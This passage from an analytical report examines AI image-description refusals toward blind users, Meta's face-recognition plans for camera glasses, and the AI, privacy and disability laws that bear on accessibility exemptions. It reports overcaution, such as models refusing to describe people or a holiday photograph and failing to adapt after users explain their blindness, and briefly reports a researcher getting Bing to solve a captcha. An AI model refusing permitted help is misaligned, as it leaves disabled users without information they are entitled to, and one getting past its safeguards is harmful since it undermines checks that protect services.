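When one tester suggested that people could ask a sighted volunteer instead, others replied that this would be unpleasant for the volunteer and might get the user banned. Two testers also said some volunteers they had spoken to seemed to be children. So a refusal to describe sexual images is harder to get around than the one about the thermostat, although such images are probably a small share of what blind people want described.

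The usual reasons for refusing still apply. A model cannot easily determine whether the person in a picture consented to its being shared, and it cannot always confirm that the person is an adult. These reasons are stronger than those for refusing to describe a smile, but they don't explain a refusal to describe a man's holiday photograph of his wife.

### Captchas, copyrighted text and synthetic voices

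In 2023, OpenAI worried that a model able to solve any captcha would let software into services meant for people. It measured how well GPT-4V solved captchas but published no refusal rate. Other safeguards were weak at the time. Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to decode a captcha, though its reply noted that captchas exist to keep out bots like itself. A blind person stuck on a sign-up page needs this help, but a fraudster could also use it to open fake accounts.

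There is less evidence about refusals to read copyrighted text. The text refusals in the diary study mostly concerned sensitive content, so they don't show how often a model declines to read out a page of a book word for word.

None of the studies described here tested voice services, so it is also unknown how many people losing their speech have been refused a synthetic copy of their own voice. They have to record their voice while they still can, so even a successful appeal may come too late.

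### What nobody has measured

The newest model in these studies dates from October 2025, so the results do not establish what the leading models of late 2026 will describe. The low refusal rates of some 2025 models suggest that refusals to describe people may have become rarer. However, those models and GPT-4o come from different companies, so comparing them does not isolate change over time. Policies can also change quickly in either direction, as Be My AI's testers found in September 2023.

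No one has published a large-scale measure of how often AI models refuse blind people in ordinary use. OpenAI reported how many descriptions Be My AI's testers requested each day, but not what share its model refused. The diary study covers 20 experienced users and one model. The two audits used scripted questions, and no blind people took part as users.

Even less is known about what people do after a refusal. Martz called a volunteer, Michael tried a workaround, and some participants in the diary study stopped. Others explain that they are blind. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight blind or visually impaired people use ChatGPT with a live camera. Some of its replies were requests to check things by eye or suggestions to find a sighted person. Participants told it about their sight, but it never fully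 adapted.

The harm from a refusal depends heavily on what the user does next. A user who rewords the question and gets an answer loses a few seconds, but if the only alternative is to show a stranger a bank statement, some people will leave it unread. To measure the harm, researchers would have to record each refusal as it happens and ask the user later that day whether they got the information, and from whom.

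## Should blind people be able to identify faces when others cannot?

Face identification is the hardest case for an accessibility exemption because the blind user gets the benefit while the risk falls on a bystander, who may not want him to know her name. When an AI model reads out his tax letter, by contrast, he bears most of the risk himself. The question is also practical, because Meta has worked on face recognition for its camera glasses and considered offering it to blind people first.

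"Face recognition" can mean several things, and an argument for allowing one may not justify allowing another. Suppose a blind woman arrives at a party wearing camera glasses. She might want to know what the man by the window looks like, whether her friend Anna has come, whether any of her Facebook friends are in the room, or the name of a guest she has never met.

### Four ways to process a face

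A model only has to turn a picture into words to describe the man by the window. The other requests require a faceprint, a list of numbers that software computes from a face. Developers train the software so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares each new faceprint with stored ones and reports a match if one is close enough.

| Act | How it works | What the system has to store |
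|---|---|---|
| Describing a face | A model puts what is visible into words, such as "a bearded man, laughing" | Nothing after it has answered, though the company may keep the picture |
| Recognising an enrolled person | The user photographs a friend and adds a name, and the device looks for that face later | Faceprints and names of people the user chose |
| Matching against contacts | The company makes faceprints from pictures of the user's online contacts | Faceprints of the contacts, including those who have never used the product |
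| Searching for a stranger | Software compares the face with pictures collected from the web | Faceprints of millions of people |

In 2016 Facebook began describing photographs to blind users, telling them, for example, that one might contain "four people, smiling, outside", as Biometric Update reported. People can also look up strangers by face with ordinary equipment. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to face search engines, including PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026).

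Even a system that can recognize only Anna has to compute a faceprint for every guest in view, including strangers, because it can't rule anyone out without comparing their face with hers. A careful designer would make the device immediately delete the faceprints that don't match.

The more faces the software stores, the more often it gives a wrong name. Suppose it confuses two people once in every million comparisons. If the user has enrolled 200 friends, a stranger has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off a false match. If the software compares him with three billion people, it will produce about 3,000 false matches. A blind user could not look through the suggested pictures and reject the wrong ones, as a sighted user could. She can check a match with a friend by asking "Anna?", though this gets awkward if the software is often wrong.

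### What blind people want to know about others

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in July 2026 that blind people's most common request to the company was to know who was in the room. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're not asking for a global central database of faces." He said they wanted to know which of the people they already knew were present. Bosworth gave no figures, and he has a commercial interest in the product.

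Some blind people evidently want less information about others than a sighted person gets by looking. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier study in which visually impaired people tried a face recognition app and preferred it to recognise only their friends, to protect other people's privacy. In another study, visually impaired camera users felt uncomfortable learning bystanders' gender and appearance, although any sighted person could see both. However, the testers who protested when Be My AI stopped describing faces wanted more information than the app would give them.

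Participants in the 2024 diary study rarely asked for descriptions of people, but they had to aim a phone to get one. Aaron Preece, the blind editor of the American Foundation for the Blind's magazine, told Philstar (2026) that a head-worn camera is much more intuitive than a phone that has to be pointed in the right direction. A blind person entering a party is unlikely to sweep a phone across the guests, so the study is weak evidence of what they would ask camera glasses.

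Bosworth also described requests from veterans with brain injuries, who wanted to know who they were talking to and their history with that person. An exemption for blind people alone would exclude them. Serving them would require the system to store notes about each acquaintance as well as a face and a name.

### What bystanders will accept

Bystanders tend to be more accepting of a camera when a disabled person is using it. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of earlier research, bystanders found smart glasses more acceptable if the glasses helped a visually impaired wearer, but they still limited what information they would share.

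Blind people are bystanders too. Zhao and colleagues asked 90 visually impaired and 96 sighted people to rate their comfort as bystanders in 12 situations involving cameras, from 1 (extremely uncomfortable) to 5 (extremely comfortable). The two groups did not differ significantly overall, but sighted people were significantly less comfortable around smart glasses. Visually impaired people gave their lowest average score, 2.09, to a stranger wearing smart glasses in a public bathroom. In every situation, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell that a camera was in use.

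The researchers then interviewed 16 of the visually impaired respondents. Twelve were more tolerant of a camera if its user had a disability, and one explained, "I have to do the same thing." Some still expected these users to respect limits. The interviews are weak evidence of what sighted bystanders think, since they are less likely to have relied on a camera.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China. The bystanders wanted significantly more control over the sharing of their data, and more say before recording began, than the wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, between 65% and 90% of bystanders would take some defensive action. The survey did not focus on blind wearers, so it shows how widely the two groups disagree when disability is not considered.

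A bystander can only make allowances for a blind wearer if he knows she is blind. He could tell from a white cane, but many people with low vision don't carry one, and the glasses look ordinary. She could announce her disability to the room, but then she would give up some of her privacy to reassure other people about theirs. Wang and colleagues asked 20 people to assess 12 privacy technologies and found a similar conflict, since making wearers accountable meant making them identify themselves.

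Some blind people see additional cameras as a threat. People interviewed for *StreetNav* (2023), a project that uses street cameras to guide blind pedestrians, disagreed about surveillance. One blind participant thought that nobody on a public street should expect to go unseen. Another felt "even less safe" with more surveillance because of how police treat disabled people.

None of these studies asked bystanders to compare the four ways of processing a face. A man might not mind if a blind guest's glasses described his beard but object strongly if they looked up his name. Researchers could test this with a survey that varied the wearer's disability and what the glasses did.

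### Meta's Name Tag

Biometric Update reports that Meta considered face recognition for the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical questions. That November, Meta also shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photographs.

In May 2025, an internal document from Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, set out a plan to add face recognition, called Name Tag, to Meta's smart glasses. Meta would release it first to people attending a conference for the blind, then to the general public. The document recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment" when the company's likely critics would be busy with other concerns. Meta did not release the feature at the conference that year.

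The New York Times revealed the plan on 13 February 2026, in a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*. People involved told the newspaper that Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognise. The options included people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform and anyone with a public account on a site such as Instagram, including strangers. The glasses would not be able to look up everyone the wearer encountered.

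On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put much of the Name Tag software into its Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Parts of the software had been there since January. Meta had never switched on the feature, which would have turned faces into faceprints and compared them with a database on the user's phone. It would have cropped pictures of faces it didn't recognise and stored them on the phone for later processing.

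The code suggests that Meta was considering recognising more people than those a user had enrolled. It included a link for opening a recognised person's profile, and the database could receive updates from Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026). Both features would make sense if Meta planned to supply faceprints of people with accounts on its platforms. But outsiders can't tell from dormant code which faces the company would have included, or whether it had decided.

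Meta removed nearly all the code the day after WIRED's report. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, had dismissed questions about how the system would work, saying "the feature does not exist". Bosworth called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". Before publication, Meta had declined to tell WIRED how long the app would keep pictures of unrecognised people or whether it would ever send them to the company. Meta also would not say whether it was building the tool for blind users.

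A month later, Bosworth spoke about blind people's requests in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson and confirmed that Meta was exploring face recognition. Glasses that recognise only people the wearer knows would be a much narrower product than glasses that recognise anyone with a public Instagram account. But Bosworth was describing an aim, and Meta had not committed to that limit.

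### Privacy groups and blindness organisations

Privacy groups want Meta to abandon the feature. On the day of the New York Times report, EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission and nine states to block it. EPIC warned that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship and medical clinics. In an April letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), 75 organisations called on Meta to keep all face recognition out of its wearable devices. They argued that stalkers could use the glasses to find victims and that immigration agents, some of whom had already worn Meta glasses on duty, could use them to pick out targets. They rejected any design compromise because they considered the technology itself dangerous.

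The letter does not discuss blind users, and no blindness organisation signed it. Its examples mostly concern strangers, but its demand would also stop a blind woman's glasses from recognising her husband. A sighted stalker doesn't need glasses to recognise someone he already knows, so these examples are a much weaker argument against letting glasses identify people the wearer knows. A disability group, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, signed an earlier coalition letter published by Consumer Federation of America (2026).

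US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Ron Wyden came closer to separating the different uses of face recognition. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they accepted that it "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users". They asked Meta whether users could upload pictures of people they knew and, in a separate question, whether the company would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles. They also asked how Meta would check that everyone in a user's collection had consented.

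The two largest American membership organisations of blind people have not taken a position in their recent resolutions. The National Federation of the Blind (2025, 2026) lists 21 resolutions for 2025 and 16 for 2026, and none is about face recognition or smart glasses, though the 2026 list includes a demand that Meta fix accessibility defects in Facebook. The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) does not address face recognition either. Delegates rejected a proposal to call speakers' detailed self-descriptions irrelevant, so members may disagree about how much appearance matters.

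The American Council of the Blind also works with Meta, distributing the glasses to blind veterans and running training sessions with a Meta grant, according to its *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*. This lets its members tell Meta what they need, but it also gives the organisation a reason to avoid a public dispute with Meta. Neither organisation's silence is evidence that its members support or oppose Name Tag.

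### Was accessibility a cover?

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks Meta used blind people to make an intrusive product acceptable. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026) calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" and compares the plan to a Ring advertisement that showed its cameras finding lost puppies, a use nobody could object to.

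Aboulafia accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful, but argues that developers should reduce the conflict between access and privacy instead of exploiting disabled people's willingness to give up privacy. She adds that disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and partner violence, and that blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording. She expects the public to blame disabled users if the product causes harm. She quotes the American Foundation for the Blind's description of the glasses as "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

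The conference plan alone doesn't prove her case. Blind people have the most to gain from face recognition, so a company that sincerely wanted to help them might also release it to them first, and they could find faults before millions of other people used it. The advice to launch while critics were distracted is more damaging to Meta, but it shows that the company expected opposition, not that it had no interest in helping blind users.

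The scope of the plan is better evidence for Aboulafia's view. Bosworth himself said that blind users asked which of their acquaintances were present, but Meta considered identifying strangers with public accounts. It also planned to give the feature to everyone soon after the conference. A real accessibility exemption would have limited the feature to eligible people or to what they needed.

Much of the help blind people get from the glasses doesn't depend on recognising anyone. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) features Donald Overton, a blind veteran who uses his glasses to read menus and find his way through airports. In an account published by the Southeast ADA Center, a blind man's Meta glasses described what his companion was wearing, the kind of detail Meta's glasses had refused to give Perez in 2024. Meta could drop Name Tag and still sell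 blind people a useful product, but it wouldn't tell them which of their friends were at a party.

### What parity with sighted people would justify

The main argument for an exemption is parity, the idea that a blind person should be able to learn what a sighted person in the same place would learn by looking. Sighted people recognise their friends from across a room but can't tell a stranger's name from his face. Parity is therefore a much stronger argument for letting blind people use AI to recognise people they know than for letting them use it to identify strangers.

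The argument for equal access fully supports describing people to blind users. Every sighted guest at a party can see that the man by the window has a beard and is laughing, so telling a blind guest reveals nothing he was hiding from the room. Description also meets some needs that might seem to require a name. When a blind woman answers her door, the model can tell her that the visitor is wearing a courier's uniform and read out his badge.

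Parity also supports recognising people the user has enrolled, since sighted people don't need permission to remember a face, although consent is a difficulty. It seems reasonable to ask Anna before storing her faceprint. But suppose the blind woman has a violent former husband who might turn up at the party. He would not consent, and a strict consent rule would deny her the warning a sighted woman would get from seeing him come in.

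A faceprint is still riskier than a memory, because someone can copy it, steal it or demand it from a company. The device can reduce this risk by keeping enrolled faceprints on the phone and deleting everyone else's immediately. It could also require the user to enrol people in person and limit enrolments to a few hundred. That would cover many people's friends and colleagues but be of little use to an agency with a watch list of 50,000. A sighted abuser could enrol his victim, but he can already recognise her, so the device would add fairly little unless he left it somewhere to detect her.

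Parity with sighted people only partly justifies matching faces against a blind user's contacts. Her Facebook friends may include people she has never met, whom she wouldn't recognise if she could see, and may leave out people she knows, such as her neighbour. Her contacts have also agreed to connect online, not to be identified in the street by a pair of glasses. Meta could ask each contact to opt in, which would spare the user from enrolling them herself. She could still enrol people she has met who don't use Facebook.

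Parity with sighted people does not justify identifying strangers, whether through public Instagram accounts or a web search. A sighted guest at a party who wants to know a stranger's name has to ask, and a blind guest can do the same. Celebrities are an exception because sighted people recognise them too, but a short list of famous faces would be enough to identify them.

This conclusion depends on what sighted people can do. Some already upload photographs of strangers to face search engines. If a search engine is legal for them, a blind customer can fairly demand a version that works with her screen reader, with the same limits as everyone else. She cannot justify an exemption by appealing to equal access if the law bans such searches for sighted people.

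People can often see when someone is looking at them, but they may not notice when a pair of glasses recognises them. A sound would alert both sighted and blind bystanders, and several of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed already listen for camera shutters. But it would also draw attention to the blind wearer every time she checked who was in the room. Bystanders could reasonably insist on a warning for a search that could name a stranger, but a warning is harder to justify when the glasses only recognise someone she knows, such as her husband.

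## What do AI laws, disability laws and device bans already say?

Few rules that restrict AI or camera glasses make an exception for disabled people. The EU's AI Act could allow emotion recognition that helps blind workers, but only under a medical exception. California's legislature passed a bill with a clearer exemption for smart glasses in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it a month later. Even without an exemption, general disability law may sometimes require a company to relax a refusal, but no well-known case has tested this.

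### Emotions at work and in education

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except "for medical or safety reasons". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It is meant to protect workers and students, who can't easily object when an employer or school watches their faces. EU lawmakers also doubted that the technology works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

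A blind employee might want to use emotion recognition herself, to find out whether the colleagues listening to her presentation look bored. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* accept this use under the medical exception. They give the example of emotion recognition that assists autistic employees or students, or that would "improve accessibility for those who are blind or deaf". A footnote adds that such systems could help people understand their colleagues' emotions.

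Other passages in the guidelines make this example hard to rely on. They say that employers and schools should interpret the exception narrowly and use emotion recognition only where strictly necessary. They suggest a written expert opinion on the specific use as a safeguard. They also take "therapeutic uses" to mean CE-marked medical devices, whose makers have declared that they meet EU rules. An ordinary app that describes pictures is not a medical device. An employer could argue that the app needs no CE mark because helping a blind worker isn't therapy, but the guidelines don't settle the point. Nor can they bind a court. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

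Much of what a blind person wants to know falls outside the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but observing that the person is smiling does not, so the ban gives a company no reason to refuse to describe a smile. A model can also tell a blind employee that her manager is frowning and leave her to work out why, as a sighted colleague would.

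The ban also protects only workers and students. For instance, a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. By the same logic, a blind shop assistant could use an app that interprets customers' moods without the medical exception, but would need the exception to use it on colleagues.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", which places extra duties on the companies that make or use it. For stand-alone systems, most of these duties will begin on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

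While the EU was drafting the law, the European Disability Forum (2021) asked for a ban on emotion recognition by both public authorities and private bodies, with an exception only for certain research. Disabled people have reason to fear having these systems used on them. A system trained on typical faces could easily misread someone with facial paralysis, and that person might lose a job because of the error.

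### Race, manipulation and accessible design

The AI Act separately bans systems that use people's biometric data, such as their facial features, to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. This ban has no exception for disability, but the guidelines allow systems to categorise people by skin or eye colour, and they exclude clothes and accessories from the definition of biometric categorisation. A model can therefore tell a blind man that a guest has dark skin and wears a cross. The guidelines limit the ban to systems whose objective is to infer traits such as race or religion, so it is less clear whether the ban covers a general model that occasionally guesses someone's ethnicity.

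EPR, a network of disability service providers, summarises another provision as a ban on AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour and cause harm. This could apply to an app that manipulates people with intellectual disabilities into spending money they can't afford. The ban is of little use against refusals, because a model that declines to read a letter for a blind person withholds help but doesn't manipulate him.

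The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that these comply "with accessibility requirements" in two existing directives (SpringLex, 2024). They should do so "by design", according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *EU AI Act* that the duty applies only where EU accessibility legislation already covers the product or service.

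This duty concerns whether a disabled person can operate a system. If a bank uses a high-risk system to assess loan applicants, for example, a blind applicant's screen reader should be able to read the form and the result. A picture-describing app with properly labelled buttons could meet the same requirements and still refuse to describe people in any picture.

Article 50(2) of the act requires companies to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video, except where the AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing". This exception covers routine editing tools, such as spelling correctors, rather than assistive technology for disabled people. It does not exempt the AI voice of someone who can no longer speak. The mark need not be audible, but it could cause trouble for that person if phone companies or websites started blocking marked audio. According to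 Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It left the emotion ban, the ban on exploiting disability and the accessibility duty unchanged, and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble lists "refusal training" among the safeguards companies could use. The new bans cover generating or altering realistic material, so describing a man's holiday photograph of his wife almost certainly falls outside them, but a nervous company might still extend refusal training to every request that involves nudity.

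### Artificial voices on the telephone

The most direct proposal for an AI accessibility exemption in the United States concerned robocalls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. In February 2024, weeks after an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling was aimed at fraud and political deception, but a woman with motor neurone disease who types her words for a synthetic voice to speak may also technically break the law if she phones a plumber's mobile without his prior consent. The recipient of an illegal call can claim at least $500.

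In August 2024 the FCC proposed to exempt calls that people with speech or hearing disabilities make using technology, including AI, designed to help them communicate by phone. The FCC wanted to protect the public from AI robocalls without deterring disabled people from using AI to speak. The exemption would not cover advertising or telemarketing, and the person called could not be charged for the call. These conditions dealt with the most likely abuse, because a telemarketer who falsely claimed a speech disability would still not qualify.

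The FCC did not propose that callers register or prove their disability, although it had spent years tightening registration for the relay services. Leaving out those requirements seems right because a synthetic voice on an ordinary phone line, unlike a relay call, costs the public nothing. A year after proposing the exemption, the FCC had not adopted it.

A disabled woman who uses a synthetic voice to call a plumber is unlikely to be sued. The greater danger is that a phone company or voice software developer treats every synthetic voice as a suspected robocall and blocks it. The exemption would give these companies a reason to distinguish her call from a scam, but it wouldn't require them to connect it.

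### Courts that confiscate smart glasses

On 20 July 2026, New York became the first state to ban smart glasses from its courts, according to Andrus (2026) in *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings*. The ban covers state, county, town and village courts and is meant to stop people from secretly recording proceedings, which New York law forbids. Earlier that year, members of Mark Zuckerberg's security team wore smart glasses to his trial in California, where the judge warned them not to record.

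*Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), the memo that announced the ban, contains no exception or accommodation for disabled people. The ban "applies to all individuals entering court facilities", including witnesses, lawyers and the courts' own employees. Visitors must hand their smart glasses to uniformed staff before entering. The attached notice tells people with prescription lenses to bring "a regular pair of glasses", but these would not help a blind man who uses the camera to find the right courtroom and read the papers his opponent hands him.

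The blind man may still have a right to keep the glasses. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires state bodies to make reasonable modifications to their rules, and in *Tennessee v. Lane* (2004) the Supreme Court held that disabled people can sue a state that denies them access to its courts. A judge could let him use the glasses for navigation, or provide a human reader. But the officer at the door has a memo that applies to everyone, and the man may have a hearing in ten minutes. The courts could easily have included a sentence in the memo on how to request an accommodation.

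In August 2026, courts in England and Wales announced a similar policy under which staff confiscate AI glasses at the entrance, according to the Workplace Privacy Report.

### California's vetoed exemption

California's Senate Bill 1130 took a more careful approach. Its criminal provisions would have banned using a wearable device to record people without their explicit consent in private areas of a business, such as changing rooms. They would also have banned disabling the light or sound that warns others of a recording. Either offence could have brought a fine of up to $1,500, a year in jail or both.

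The disability exemption grew as the bill advanced. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130* (2026), which analyzes the April version, mentions no such exemption. By late June the bill exempted hearing aids and communication devices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026). This exemption would have helped deaf people but not blind people.

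The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), exempts "the use of assistive technology" by anyone who meets the Americans with Disabilities Act's definition of disability. The person must be using it for "activities of daily living" or to support "functional needs" related to the disability. The bill does not require a certificate, and a prosecutor would presumably have questioned eligibility only after a complaint.

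Suppose a blind man in a shop's changing area asks his glasses whether his shirt matches his trousers, and the camera catches another customer undressing. The bill's definition of "capture" excludes temporary processing if nothing is stored or sent to another person. If the glasses produced the description themselves and deleted the picture, he would not need the exemption. If they sent the picture to the AI company's servers, a court might have to decide whether the company counts as another person. A video call to a Be My Eyes volunteer would clearly send the images to another person. The exemption should protect him in all these cases, but it does nothing for the other customer, because it doesn't require anyone to delete the picture.

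The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* objects that the exemption creates "serious legal ambiguity" for consumer smart glasses, which have both assistive and ordinary uses. The think tank generally opposes regulation, but this objection has merit. The exemption covers hearing aids, communication devices and "similar devices and technologies", and a prosecutor could argue that glasses sold mainly for taking holiday videos are not similar. Still, the exemption depends on what the person is using the device for, so a court would probably allow a blind man to ask his glasses for a description but not to record a stranger for fun.

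A less obvious flaw in the bill is that its exemption applies only to the criminal section. A separate civil chapter bans using technology to disable a recording indicator and has no exemption for disabled people. If a blind woman's glasses beeped every time they described a room, she could silence them without committing a crime but still face a civil penalty of up to $2,500, and nobody could legally sell her a tool to do it. The e-book exemption has the same flaw.

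Both houses passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) reports that he thought the bill defined wearable recording devices too broadly, and that he noted California already bans recording people without consent in private spaces. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he worried the bill would cover some smartwatches, but agreed that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response". Neither article mentions any objection to the disability exemption, so it could reappear in a narrower bill.

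Louisiana passed a law in 2026 that requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking to when they are recording or transcribing, with certain exceptions. Deaf people who use glasses to display live captions are transcribing, so the scope of those exceptions matters a great deal to them. A Pennsylvania House committee approved a bill in October that would stop devices from using biometric data to identify anyone but the user, Sataua adds. Without an exception, the bill would prevent a blind woman's glasses from recognising her husband, as well as the strangers that Meta considered including in Name Tag.

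### Europe's data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gave its first views on smart glasses in October 2026. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* lists "disability aid" among the uses of the glasses, with audio assistance and hazard warnings as examples. The statement does not treat that use differently when it sets out who must comply with data protection law.

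A blind wearer is often also exempt because the EU's general data protection law does not apply to anyone, disabled or not, who processes personal data for purely personal or household purposes. The board interprets this exception narrowly. It would cover a blind man who photographs his friends at dinner and shares the picture with one of them, but not if he posted it publicly or wore the glasses for work, where he may need them just as much.

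His exemption does not cover the company behind the glasses. If its AI analyses a picture that includes other people to answer his question, the company may itself have to comply with data protection law. The board warns such companies not to rely on users to inform bystanders. A company could respond by deleting pictures quickly and explaining clearly what it does with them, but refusing to describe people at all would be simpler.

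### Biometric privacy laws

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is probably the American biometric law that companies fear most, because individuals can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about the faceprints it made from users' photographs. The law requires companies and individuals to get a "written release" before collecting someone's faceprint, and it has no exception for disabled people.

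However, the law treats description differently from recognition. Its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". A smile isn't listed, but it is the same kind of information. A company that only turns a picture into words, without measuring the geometry of a face, therefore has a good argument that it needs no release. This makes the law a much weaker reason to refuse to describe a friend's hair than a cautious legal department might think.

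Glasses that identify a blind woman's friends at a party make a faceprint of every guest, so the law, read literally, would require a release from all of them. Keeping the faceprints on her own device might protect the company. In 2022 an Illinois appeal court dismissed a case against Apple over its face and fingerprint unlocking because users, not Apple, controlled the data on their phones. But that reasoning could make the user herself liable, since the law also applies to individuals. A lawsuit against her seems unlikely, but a disability exemption would remove the doubt.

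Texas restricts capturing faceprints "for a commercial purpose" without notice and consent. A blind person who uses face-recognition glasses to identify friends at a party has no commercial purpose, but the company that sells the glasses does. The Texas law has no disability exception either. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case about faceprints. That sum alone could explain why a company would rather disable a feature for everyone than test whether the law allows it for blind users.

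Most American city bans on face recognition, including San Francisco's, restrict only the city's own agencies. In 2021, Portland, Oregon, also banned private entities from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. The ban has exceptions for unlocking one's own device and for face detection in social media apps, but none specifically for helping a blind person. It also exempts face recognition that a business needs to comply with other laws. That exemption would apply if disability law required a business to offer face recognition, but nobody has established that disability law requires this.

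### Can disability law override a refusal?

Some exemptions might be unnecessary if disability law already required AI companies to adjust their refusals. The American law most likely to require this is Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers private businesses open to the public. They must make "reasonable modifications in policies, practices, or procedures" when disabled people need them to use a service, unless the changes would "fundamentally alter" the service.

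A rule that treats everyone alike can still violate this duty. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), a professional golf tour required every player to walk the course. Casey Martin had a circulatory disorder that made walking painful and dangerous, and the Supreme Court held that the tour had to let him ride in a cart. A blind man could argue that a ban on describing faces is similar, because it applies to all users but only blind users depend on the descriptions.

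An AI company would have several replies:

- It may not be the kind of business that the law covers. The law lists places such as hotels and shops, and appeal courts disagree about online services. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, requires a connection to a physical place, while the First Circuit, based in Boston, does not.
- It may say that the blind man already gets the same service as everyone else. Martin could not safely compete without a cart, but a blind man can use an AI model for a great deal without hearing about faces.
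- Federal rules do not require a business to stock "accessible or special goods". A bookshop, for instance, doesn't have to sell braille books. The blind man could answer that the model can already describe faces and the company only has to stop preventing it. This is a good answer if the restriction is in the operator's instructions, but a weaker one if the company would have to retrain the model.
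- It may cite safety. The rules allow "legitimate safety requirements", but these must rest on "actual risks" and not "mere speculation". A company could easily show an actual risk in naming strangers. It would struggle to show one in describing a friend's smile.

His case would be strongest against an app made for describing pictures, in a court that applies Title III to online businesses, over a restriction that the operator could lift by changing its instructions. If he won, he could get a court order and his legal costs, but no damages under Title III. There is no well-known ruling in which a court ordered, or declined to order, an AI company to change a refusal for a disabled user. The best-documented complaints, about Be My AI and Meta's glasses, went to the companies themselves.

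Britain's Equality Act 2010 might suit such a claim better. It requires service providers, including those without physical premises, to take reasonable steps when one of their practices puts disabled people at a "substantial disadvantage" compared with people who aren't disabled. If a sighted person can see the smile and a blind person cannot learn about it, the disadvantage is fairly easy to describe. It would be harder to determine whether lifting the refusal is a reasonable step.

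The European Accessibility Act covers only a list of products and services, which Hogan Lovells says includes self-service terminals, consumer banking, transport booking and online shopping. A general AI model isn't on the list in its own right, though a chatbot inside a bank's app could be part of a covered service. Like the accessibility duty in the AI Act, the law mainly concerns whether disabled people can perceive and operate the service. A blind customer could complain that his screen reader can't read the chatbot's answers, but he would have a much weaker complaint if he could read them and the chatbot had refused his request.

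EU law gives disabled people more help at work. According to the European Union, employers must provide reasonable accommodation, and failing to do so without justification may be illegal discrimination. A blind employee whose AI model refuses to describe the people in a presentation could ask her employer for a different tool or help from a colleague. But her claim would be against the employer, which may have no control over the model.

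The UN disability convention supports equal access to information but binds governments, not companies. It commits them to "urging private entities" that serve the public to provide information in accessible formats, which is a weak obligation. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. The European Union is a party, so the convention influences how courts interpret EU law, but a blind user could not simply sue OpenAI under it.

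### How the rules compare

The table shows how each rule handles the six parts of an exemption. "Clear" means the rule settles the point, "vague" means it leaves room for dispute, and "missing" means it has no provision on the point. The table omits the AI Act's accessibility duty and its ban on exploiting disability because neither lifts a restriction.

| Rule | Who qualifies | What it allows | Who may act | Conditions | Proof of eligibility | Expiry |
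|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
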